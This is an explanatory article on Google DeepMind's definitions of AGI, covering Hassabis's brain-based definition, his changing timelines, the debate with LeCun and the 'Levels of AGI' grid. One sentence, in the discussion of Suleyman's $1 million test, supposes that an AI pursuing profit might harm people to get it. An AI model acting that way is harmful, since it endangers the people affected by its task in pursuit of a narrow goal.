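# How Google DeepMind defines AGI: Hassabis's appeal to the human brain and the "Levels of AGI" framework

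## What Hassabis means by AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system roughly as capable as a human across the range of cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, writing or planning. People disagree about how capable and how broad it has to be. Two well-known definitions come from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, requires AGI to have every human cognitive capability, and cites the brain as the only known proof that such a system is possible. "Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues, grades systems on how well they perform and across how many tasks.

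Mark Gubrud coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant machines that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over from people in almost any industrial or military operation. The term didn't catch on until after 2001, when Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title. Gubrud's definition compared machines with both the human brain and the jobs people do. Much of the current disagreement over AGI comes from the fact that Hassabis defines it by the first comparison and OpenAI by the second.

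Hassabis came to AI from computer science and cognitive neuroscience, according to the biographical note in Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*. He founded DeepMind with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Its AlphaGo program beat a world champion at Go in 2016, and its AlphaFold 2 program solved protein structure prediction in 2020, work for which Hassabis later shared a Nobel Prize. He is now chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Legg is the lab's Chief AGI Scientist, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

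In September 2026, companies began to dispute the definition of AGI. OpenAI released a model, GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Legg told the Financial Times that this was premature. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. The definition had also once had financial consequences, because OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft made AGI a contractual trigger. Brockman told reporters that this no longer applied and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras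 Tour*, concluded from this that the word had become marketing.

### "And I mean all"

At Davos in January 2026, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked Hassabis about a suggestion from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AGI is under-defined and that everyone should agree the field has passed it and is now heading for superintelligence. "I'm sure he does wish that, but absolutely not," Hassabis replied, according to the transcript Kantrowitz published as *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*. He said that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain" and that it had always had a scientific definition. He defined it as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can", and stressed that he meant all of them.

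The claim that AGI has a long-standing scientific definition is too strong. Gubrud wrote about industry and war as much as about minds, and researchers have since proposed several incompatible tests. But Hassabis has a definite idea of his own, and he explained what "all" includes.

Hassabis's definition of AGI includes the best that humans have done. He wants a system that could produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, and a new genre of art, as Picasso or Mozart did, whereas today's systems make a pastiche of what exists. The definition also includes learning, which he calls "synonymous with intelligence", and he takes the "general" in AGI to mean the ability to pick up new knowledge in any domain. It includes long-term planning, such as a student spending four years on a degree to get a better job in ten. He also added "physical intelligence", the bodily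 control of an elite athlete, which goes beyond what most people mean by cognition. Because the definition covers "all" human cognitive capabilities, it also requires consistency, since a system that proves theorems but fumbles something easy lacks a capability that nearly every person has.

In January, the gap was easiest to describe for learning. Language models learn during training, but afterwards the underlying model stays the same, whatever it reads. Hassabis wants experience to change the model over time, but said "that technique has not been cracked yet." He guessed that AGI needed one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas like continual learning, memory and planning. The AGI Society has since reported GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts agents into unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when an adapter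 preserved its reasoning between requests. So Astra works out new environments very well, and most of what it lacked in the standard set-up was memory within the task. Such memory is still some way from the lasting change through experience that Hassabis wants.

Kantrowitz objected that a system with everything on this list would be superintelligent. "Of course not," said Hassabis, because individual humans have done these things: "It's rare, but it's possible with the human brain architecture." For him, superintelligence means doing what human brains can't, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or plugging weather satellites into one's head. His answer works for each item on the list but less well for the whole list, since he also wants one system with the potential to do it "across all these domains", and no human has been Einstein, Mozart and an Olympic athlete. He is describing the best performances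 of the whole species combined. One can reasonably call that human-level, because humans achieved each of them, but it is a much higher standard than matching one person.

Hassabis's definition is also very different from OpenAI's. The company's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Hassabis requires all human cognitive abilities, while the charter requires only those needed for that work. Software that outperformed nearly every accountant, programmer and lawyer at their jobs could go a long way towards meeting the charter's definition without ever having an original idea, but Hassabis would not call it AGI. The charter's test could also overlook a discovery like general relativity, which had almost no economic value in 1915. OpenAI's definition is stricter only in requiring the system to outperform people, whereas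 Hassabis would accept one that matches them.

Hassabis also questioned companies' hints that AGI is close. When OpenAI was preparing to put advertisements in ChatGPT, he asked why anyone on the verge of AGI would bother with ads.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis made the demand for invention concrete with what he calls the Einstein test. To pass, a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity on its own, as Einstein did by 1915. Kanchwala describes this version in *'It's Soon'*. In another version, the cutoff is 1901 and the target is Einstein's 1905 work on special relativity, the light quantum and Brownian motion.

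The cutoff is meant to separate invention from recall. A current model can reproduce the field equations because they appear thousands of times in its training data. A model that derived them when they were absent from its training data would have come up with a theory in Hassabis's sense.

The two versions are not equally hard. A corpus that runs to 1911 includes Einstein's early work towards general relativity. He published the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend starlight, getting half the correct value. The system would start with some of the key ideas but would still have much of the mathematics to work out. A 1901 cutoff excludes evidence that Einstein had. His argument for light quanta drew on Philipp Lenard's measurements of the photoelectric effect, published in 1902, so a system that missed the light quantum might just have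 lacked evidence.

Either version would be difficult to run properly. Later knowledge gets into old text through modern prefaces, editors' footnotes and wrong dates in library catalogues, and a single paragraph on curved spacetime could spoil the experiment. The people who tune the model and write its prompts know the answer, and a question like "might gravity be a matter of geometry?" gives most of it away. If examiners then search a million attempts for the one that resembles relativity, they supply the judgement that the test was meant to find in the machine. The text that survives from before 1911 is also tiny compared with what a modern model is trained on, so the model could fail for lack of data as easily as for lack of imagination.

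A clean pass would still be very strong evidence, at least of ability in physics, but a failure would show little, because every physicist alive in 1911 except Einstein and arguably David Hilbert would have failed too.

### Solving a conjecture and posing one

Mathematics offers a test that can be run today. At Davos, Hassabis distinguished "solving a math equation or a conjecture" from "coming up with a breakthrough conjecture", which he called much harder. AI systems had by then begun to solve some of the many problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Hassabis welcomed this but said, "Doesn't matter how many Erdős problems you solve." He thought it was still far from true invention or from what someone like Ramanujan could do. In June he made the same point, saying that the next hurdle for AI is to start asking questions. 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026) collected these remarks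 for Chinese readers.

AI then began solving larger problems. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which specifies where the zeros of a certain function lie and so governs how the prime numbers are spread. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) gives the details. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day. No readable version exists. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge's attempt at one exceeded 250,000 pages,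 and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

This counts as solving under the January definition, so it does not meet the bar. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a colleague who argued, within a week of the proof, that AI lacks real creativity because no AI has come up with a question on par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. The charge may be fair against the colleague, but it fails against Hassabis because he had set this standard ten months earlier and made no exception for very famous conjectures.

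AI would get better at solving problems faster than at posing them because solutions are easier to test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). A proof is the ideal case because the proof checker Lean can check whether it is correct, whereas no program can check whether a question is important.

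That is a problem for Hassabis too, because people cannot quickly judge a conjecture's importance either. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859 as something "very probable", made some "fleeting vain attempts" at a proof, and moved on because he did not need one for his immediate purpose (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Later generations of mathematicians made the hypothesis the most famous problem in the subject. If an AI system posed an equally important conjecture tomorrow, nobody would recognize its importance for years, so the criterion is not much use for deciding whether AGI has arrived.

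The evidence so far supports Hassabis. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists among November's results a candidate framework for quantizing gravity and a proposed definition of the Standard Model of particle physics on a lattice. These come closer to theory-building than any proof does, but the article reports that human researchers set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

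### The date moves

Hassabis kept a demanding definition of AGI but predicted that it would arrive sooner. In June 2025, he said AGI would let people spread out into the galaxy "beginning in 2030", as Wilkins (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*. The Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (2026) traced his statements from April to October 2026 in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*. The years in the last column are simple addition.

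| When | What he said | Reported by | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, Davos | five to ten years | Kantrowitz | 2031–2036 |
| April 2026, interview | very likely within five years | 澎湃新闻 | by 2031 |
| June 2026, Stanford's business school | three to five years, give or take one | 澎湃新闻 | about 2029–2031 |
| October 2026, Wall Street Journal | two to three years | Kanchwala | 2028–2029 |

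Kanchwala warns that outlets disagree about Hassabis's earlier estimates of when AGI will arrive. Most of the disagreement disappears once each estimate is matched to the month he gave it. Over nine months, the early end of his range moved more than two years closer and the late end more than six.

Hassabis's overall definition did not change with it. In October he still required all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. It is less clear which specific capabilities he includes. In January he added athletic control of a body, and said robotics was "still way off". In June, at Cannes, he doubted that models which improve themselves on text and code alone would reach AGI, because intelligence has to understand the physical world, according to AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026). Understanding the physical world is a weaker requirement than playing sport in it,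 and neither Kanchwala nor 澎湃新闻 mentions a bodily requirement in October. If he has dropped that requirement, part of the new optimism comes from an easier definition.

The larger part must come from what he thinks of the missing breakthroughs, but he has said little about them publicly. "It's soon," he told the Journal. "I'm updating nearer and nearer." 澎湃新闻 cites progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs, as one reason for his confidence. Isomorphic claims its software is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of how proteins bind to drug-like molecules. That is impressive, but in January he said this kind of achievement was not sufficient, and named protein folding as an example of merely solving a problem. In January he also thought systems were "nowhere near" the creativity of Picasso. He now expects them to have it by 2029, so he has presumably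 seen something on learning or invention that changed his mind. He has good reason to keep such things private, but outsiders have little evidence to check his date against.

### The DeepMind Institute's essay

On September 16, 2026, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. Its three directors, Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society, signed the opening essay. They define AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Hassabis had used nearly the same sentence in January, with "humans" instead of "brain". The essay's definition sets a higher bar than the "minimal AGI" Legg usually talks about, which he described on Google DeepMind's podcast as an agent that can do what people typically can.

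According to Constantin, the directors concede that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, and write that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". In *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind*, the French site Developpez.com reports them as saying that the systems fall short in consistency and creativity. Developers can measure consistency and improve it steadily, but "soon" is a bold prediction for creativity in Hassabis's sense, which the Einstein test is meant to assess. The essay is not company policy; according to the DeepMind Institute's disclaimer, its pieces "should not be read as Google's official view".

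Eight days later, Manyika and two colleagues published a rather different view. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive as societies of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any one model. Hassabis's definition calls for "a system", and whether a society counts as one matters in practice. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an unreleased model stronger than Astra, and Astra then formalized and verified it. The AGI Society refused to credit Astra with the result, arguing that what several systems achieve together is not necessarily an ability of any one of them. On Bratton and colleagues' view, the two models would be judged together.

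## Does the human brain prove that general intelligence is possible?

Hassabis builds his definition around the brain because, as he says in Hassabis and Manyika, it is "the only existence proof that we know of so far" that general intelligence is possible. An existence proof shows that something can exist by pointing to an actual case of it. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The brain is a physical system.
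2. The brain has general intelligence.
3. A computer can reproduce whatever the brain does that makes it intelligent.
4. Therefore a general artificial system is possible.

The steps are a reconstruction, though Hassabis has said something close to each. Anyone who thinks the mind needs an immaterial soul will reject the first premise, but few AI researchers hold that view. The second and third premises are more contested.

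If the argument works, it shows only that general intelligence is possible. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion is possible, but more than a century after Arthur Eddington proposed that fusion powers the stars, no commercial power station runs on it. Likewise, the brain can't show whether today's methods will lead to AGI, or when. Hassabis kept these questions separate from possibility in January 2026, when he said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported. His later forecast of AGI in two to three years needs evidence about recent progress in AI, which the brain doesn't provide.

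### Proof, checklist and blueprint

The brain can also serve as a checklist of abilities that a machine has to match, or as a blueprint for engineers to copy. Hassabis uses it as proof and as a checklist. He says nobody will know for sure that they have built a fully general system until it matches everything the brain's architecture can do. Despite his training in neuroscience, he doesn't treat the brain as a blueprint. He has "no doubt" that foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's chatbots, will form the backbone of any AGI, and these resemble a brain only loosely. He considers it "an open empirical question" whether making them larger will be enough.

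The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but Hassabis's checklist for AGI doesn't follow from that. With no other example to compare it to, nobody can tell which of the brain's features made it general. Hassabis avoids this problem by requiring all of them. That is the cautious choice, and it means that a machine able to master any science would fail if it had no musical ability.

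No single brain has had every ability on Hassabis's checklist, so the human brain shows only that each ability is possible separately. The third premise easily closes this gap. If one computer can reproduce Einstein's thinking and another can reproduce Mozart's, a bigger computer can hold both programs and switch between them. People might argue over whether that counts as one mind, but it would have the abilities of both.

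### "Complete BS"

In December 2025, Yann LeCun disputed the second premise. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was then leaving Meta, where he had led AI research. On a podcast, he called general intelligence "complete BS", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that human intelligence is highly specialized and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". He gave chess as one example, saying "We suck" at it. Unlike machines, people lack the memory to search through the tree of possible moves.

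Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence is the ability to do well in every computable environment. Hassabis doesn't claim that people have this ability, but he called brains "extremely general". He also found it amazing that humans had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

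Two months later, LeCun and several co-authors answered Hassabis by name in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. It is no longer very hard to write a program that plays much better than he does. They add that evolution tuned people for survival in the physical world, and that people mistake the resulting range of skills for generality because they can't see their own blind spots.

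LeCun is right about Carlsen, but losing at chess is weak evidence against generality. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reprogrammed it. LeCun's example concerns how well people perform, whereas Hassabis was talking about how many things they can learn to do. Critics of LeCun similarly argue in Fast Company (2025) that people needn't be the best at every task to count as generalists, especially compared with a calculator.

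### What a Turing machine can learn

Hassabis's main defence of human generality comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. He showed that one such machine, the universal machine, can imitate any other whose rules are written on its tape. Computer scientists generally accept that it can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Hassabis wrote that a general system, "in the Turing Machine sense", could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. He also wrote that brains and foundation models are both "approximate Turing Machines".

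Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that the brain is even approximately a universal machine. Hassabis has the better case here, because a patient person with enough pencils and paper can follow any program by hand. But being a universal machine isn't enough for general intelligence. A home computer from the 1980s is one too, apart from its limited memory, and nobody thinks it has general intelligence. It can run any program that fits in its memory, but it can't work out from experience which program it needs. Working that out is most of what intelligence means in Hassabis's own sense, which centres on learning.

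Taken literally, his claim is also false. For any program that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time, there is a sequence whose next digit is always the opposite of the program's prediction. This sequence is computable, since one only has to run the program and flip its answer. Yet the program gets every digit wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. Every computable learner has a sequence like this that it cannot learn, so if brains are approximately Turing machines, every person has one too. Hassabis's claim holds only if "learning" includes following a procedure that somebody else supplies.

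### No free lunch

Hassabis accepts one limit on general systems, the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in its best-known form in 1997. If every possible problem counts equally, all methods of learning or search do equally well on average. For example, a learner sees the binary digits 0, 0, 0 and has to guess the next one. If 0000 and 0001 are equally likely, either guess is right half the time. Expecting a pattern to continue helps only if patterns are more common than they would be by chance.

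In his post, Hassabis concluded that any finite system has to specialize to some degree around whatever it is learning. LeCun draws a stronger conclusion from the theorem in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He takes it to mean that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, and therefore that no completely general intelligence can ever exist. Goldfeder and colleagues add the argument that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

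The budget argument works only if the tasks have nothing in common. A child who learns long multiplication can solve infinitely many multiplication problems with one method. So the theorem rules out a learner that excels at everything, which Hassabis never claimed the brain was, but it doesn't establish how narrow a learner has to be.

### Counting functions

In a reply on X, LeCun used a calculation to try to show how narrow humans are. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the brain can receive 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, or about 10^301,030. A simple visual task, such as deciding whether a picture contains a cat, assigns a yes or a no to every possible input. The number of such tasks is therefore 2 multiplied by itself about 10^301,030 times.

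He then estimated how many of these tasks a brain could perform. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. At 32 bits per synapse, describing a whole brain takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) differently wired brains are possible. Even if each of them performed a different task, together they would cover a negligible fraction of the possible tasks.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't distinguish specialized minds from general ones, because every mind or machine would fail the test. A computer that stored one bit in each atom of the observable universe would have about 10^80 bits, which is also negligible compared with 10^301,030. Almost all of the tasks in LeCun's count match inputs to answers at random. The only way to describe a typical one is to list the right answer for every possible input, so nobody could state the task, let alone want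 it done. The calculation shows that humans don't have universal intelligence in the most extreme sense, and Hassabis had already said that they don't need it.

### A measure of universal intelligence

Shane Legg, Hassabis's co-founder, had worked on a better way to compare broad and narrow minds before DeepMind existed. With Marcus Hutter, he proposed to measure intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

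Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ^π

- **π** is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum Σ runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V_μ^π** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
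- **K(μ)** is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- **Υ(π)**, the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) sets how much each environment counts, and every extra bit of complexity halves it. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 30-bit description has a weight of about a billionth. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. It also means the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply, because that theorem assumes all problems count equally. The random tasks that make up most of LeCun's count are still in the sum, but their weights are so small that they hardly affect it.

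Deep Blue scores very badly on this measure. It earns a lot of reward in chess, but chess is only one fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue does nothing useful in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter show that a crude program that just keeps a table of its actions and the rewards that followed would score higher, because it picks up at least some of the structure in a huge number of environments.

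They are much less sure about people. They expect a person to do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is set up to process signals from human senses, which makes it "quite specialized". They suggest that some machine learning algorithms might even score higher. Suppose someone scrambles the pixels of every photograph in a collection in the same way. The scrambling rule can be short, so sorting the photographs becomes only a little more complex, but a person would now see only static. A program that makes no assumptions about which pixels are neighbours would learn to sort them as well as before. Human intelligence is broad across the kinds of problem that the physical world and other people present, but universal intelligence is not limited to those.

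Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The score also depends on which programming language the descriptions are written in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that a suitable choice of language can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any one environment. In a language where the everyday human world has a very short description, people would score well. Legg and Hutter's formula defines universal intelligence precisely, but we can't use it to determine how close humans come to it.

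### What remains of the disagreement

Much of the dispute is about the word "general". LeCun says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. That is the conclusion of the existence-proof argument if "general" means what Hassabis means by it, though LeCun would want another name for the result. The argument still leads to AGI as Hassabis defines it if the second premise is just that the brain has all the cognitive abilities that humans have, which nobody could deny.

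They still disagree about how much performance a system loses by being broad. Goldfeder and colleagues think it very unlikely that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry would beat a specialist at either, and they want researchers to measure how fast a system learns new skills instead of how closely it resembles a human. AlphaFold supports their view because it does one thing extremely well. Claude is evidence against it. Williams reported that a Claude model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and models in the same family also write software and answer letters. Breadth hasn't prevented these systems from doing mathematics that no specialized program had managed. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that large models contain specialized parts, and they do describe models that route each query to a subset of their parameters. But a single system with enough specialized parts would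 still have the breadth that Hassabis wants.

Hassabis has a better argument for efficient general learning than the one about Turing machines. He thinks that most things in nature, from cells to the orbits of planets, have a stable structure because they evolved and survived, and that a neural network can learn this structure. An average protein could fold in roughly 10^300 ways, yet AlphaFold learned to find the right shape from about 150,000 known examples. If the rest of nature is like this, a learner that handles only a minute share of all possible functions, and so is ridiculously narrow by LeCun's count, would still be general enough to do nearly everything that matters to people.

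The evidence for this is still one-sided, because Hassabis's lab is selective about the problems it works on. He says it looks for problems with a huge space of possible answers, a clear objective, and plenty of data or a simulator. Predicting protein structures and playing Go meet these conditions. Deciding what question to ask in physics is one of the abilities on his checklist, but it has no clear objective.

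### Could the mind be beyond computation?

The third premise would fail if the brain did something that no computer can do. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued since *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that it does, starting from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent system of formal rules that covers basic arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules can't prove. Penrose says that a human mathematician can still see that the statement is true. If so, he argues, the mathematician isn't following those rules. The same reasoning applies to any set of rules, so he concludes that mathematical understanding isn't computation.

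The weak point in Penrose's argument is the requirement that the rules be consistent. The mathematician can know that Gödel's statement is true only by knowing that the rules never lead to a contradiction. If the rules described everything a human brain does, they would be far too long and tangled for anyone to know that. They might not even be consistent, since mathematicians make mistakes. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis makes it harder to believe that outstanding mathematics needs something computers lack, but it doesn't refute Penrose, because formal proofs can be found by following rules.

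Penrose's argument also requires new physics. Ordinary quantum effects in the brain wouldn't be enough, because a quantum computer can solve some problems faster than a classical one but can't compute anything a classical one couldn't, given enough time. Legg and Hutter note that standard physics contains no law uncomputable in their sense. Penrose therefore looks to an undiscovered theory of how quantum states collapse, and so far no experiment has shown that the brain uses such physics.

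Hassabis, unlike Penrose, suspects that classical computers can model most natural systems, perhaps including many that physicists consider too complex without a quantum computer. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he says he spends his few spare moments working with colleagues on which systems these are. His existence-proof argument doesn't need a claim this broad, because it requires a computer to reproduce only the brain. AlphaFold is good evidence that some problems take far less computation than people had feared, but it has little bearing on Penrose's argument, because nobody doubted that protein folding was computable in principle. If Penrose is right about the brain, engineers might still build an artificial mind from whatever physics the brain uses, but it wouldn't be a computer in Turing's sense.

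## How "Levels of AGI" rates a system

Under Hassabis's definition, a system either is AGI or isn't. In *Levels of AGI*, eight of his colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, instead grade a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle (Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues, 2023). They posted the paper in November 2023, and their September 2025 revision keeps the same structure.

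"Levels of AGI" says that if you asked 100 AI experts what AGI means, you would probably get 100 related but different answers. It examines nine prominent definitions and proposes six principles that any definition should follow.

### Nine definitions and six principles

Several of the nine definitions concern what happens inside the machine. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for a computer that literally has a mind, and Gubrud wanted systems to rival the brain in complexity. But scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness, and the networks behind modern language models do well without learning as people do. In 1950, Turing tried to avoid this problem by asking whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation, but his test often shows only how easy people are to fool. Morris and colleagues therefore judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it works.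 They think a system could be AGI without having feelings or thinking in a human way. The complaint that a machine "doesn't really understand" then matters only if it fails at something as a result.

Morris and colleagues require a definition of AGI to cover performance as well as generality, because a model that attempts mathematics and often gets it wrong hasn't mastered it. They agree that breadth is crucial with Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots already were AGI because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt a huge variety of tasks.

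People also disagree about whether AGI needs a body. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should be able to go into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, included cooking in any kitchen in a list of five tests. Morris and colleagues say physical skills make a system more general, but they don't require them. They do require metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Developers can't prepare a system for every possible task, so a general system has to learn some of them itself. Of the framework's principles, the metacognitive requirement is the closest to Hassabis's own view of intelligence.

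If a definition based on jobs, such as OpenAI's, requires a system to replace workers before it counts as AGI, a medical licensing board could keep the system from qualifying by refusing to let it practise. Morris and colleagues ask only whether the system could do the work, so nobody has to release a dangerous system to find out how capable it is.

Another common complaint is that AI tests measure whatever is easy to score. Morris and colleagues want "ecological validity", meaning that test tasks should resemble things people value in real life for economic, social or artistic reasons. They give some credit to Suleyman's proposed test, in which an AI system must turn $100,000 into $1 million within months, because that takes many steps in the real world. But they think the test is too narrow and that a system aiming only at profit might do harm to get it.

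Their last principle is to describe a path to AGI instead of a single finish line. The model is the set of levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, which lets regulators write rules for a car that needs an attentive driver and a car that needs none, without agreeing on which of them is truly "self-driving". Altman has also moved away from a finish line. In 2024 he said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

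The nine definitions contradict one another, so the principles can't summarize them neutrally. Searle's definition fails the test of capabilities, and Marcus's list includes a physical task. Morris and colleagues had to choose among conflicting views, and some later criticism concerns their choices.

### Reading the grid

The grid has a row for each level of performance and two columns, one for narrow systems and one for general systems. A narrow system handles one clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

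| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | calculator software, compilers | people working through a computer, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | toxicity detectors, Siri, Alexa, Watson; the best language models on some tasks | not yet achieved |
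| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | artificial superintelligence (ASI), not yet achieved |

Morris and colleagues made these ratings in 2023 from published descriptions and their own experience with the products, and they call them approximations. "Not yet achieved" also refers to 2023. Early versions of the paper called Level 4 "Virtuoso", while the September 2025 version calls it "Exceptional" and keeps the same threshold.

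From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. Most adults can't do any quantum field theory, but a Competent system has to do it as well as the median person who can. A system at the 40th percentile of physicists would be rated only Emerging at physics, even though it would be better at physics than nearly everyone alive.

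A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, not its best result or its average. Suppose a system reaches the 95th percentile on four of ten tasks, the 60th on five and the 20th on one. It passes the 50th-percentile threshold on nine tasks but the 90th on only four, so it is Competent (Level 2), with some Expert abilities. Morris and colleagues haven't fixed what share of tasks a system must pass, but they expect it to be very high. If the ten tasks were all professional skills, no human would reach Level 2, because nobody is as good as the median lawyer, chemist, translator and programmer all at once.

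Under this rule, Morris and colleagues classed the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI, because they wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still Emerging on most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Morris and colleagues also listed the best language models separately as Competent Narrow AI for the few things they did well. In *Levels of AGI*, a short summary of the paper, Morris (2024) suggests that such unevenness is likely to be typical of AGI systems.

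AlphaFold has the opposite profile. It is Superhuman because it predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists, but narrow because it does only that. It would rank far above the ChatGPT of 2023 on performance alone and far below it on breadth. "Levels of AGI" captures both differences by rating performance and breadth separately.

The rating of the image generator DALL-E 2 is less convincing. Morris and colleagues call it Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. By their own rule, they should have compared it with people who can draw, and it would surely have scored lower, since it often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. They add that it may have been only Competent for ordinary users, because good prompts were so hard to write that people sold them online.

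### Which level is meant

Some disagreements about whether AGI exists are about which level counts as AGI. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging AGI. They match the definitions of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman to Competent AGI, which they think best fits most earlier uses of the term. OpenAI's definition corresponds to Level 4. So in 2023 Agüera y Arcas could say that AGI had arrived and Legg could say that it hadn't, even if they agreed about what chatbots could do.

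The same may be true of the quarrel between Brockman and Legg in September 2026. The grid can't settle it, but if Brockman had named a level, others could have checked his claim.

Hassabis's definition doesn't match any row. Level 4 requires the 99th percentile, which is well short of Einstein, since about 100 in 10,000 physicists would reach it. Level 5 is stricter than his definition on performance, because a Superhuman system has to beat the best human, while he would accept one that equals them. His definition is stricter than every level on breadth, because he wants all human cognitive capabilities and the grid requires only most. A system that outperformed everyone at nearly everything but couldn't compose music could therefore count as ASI for Morris and colleagues but not as AGI for Hassabis.

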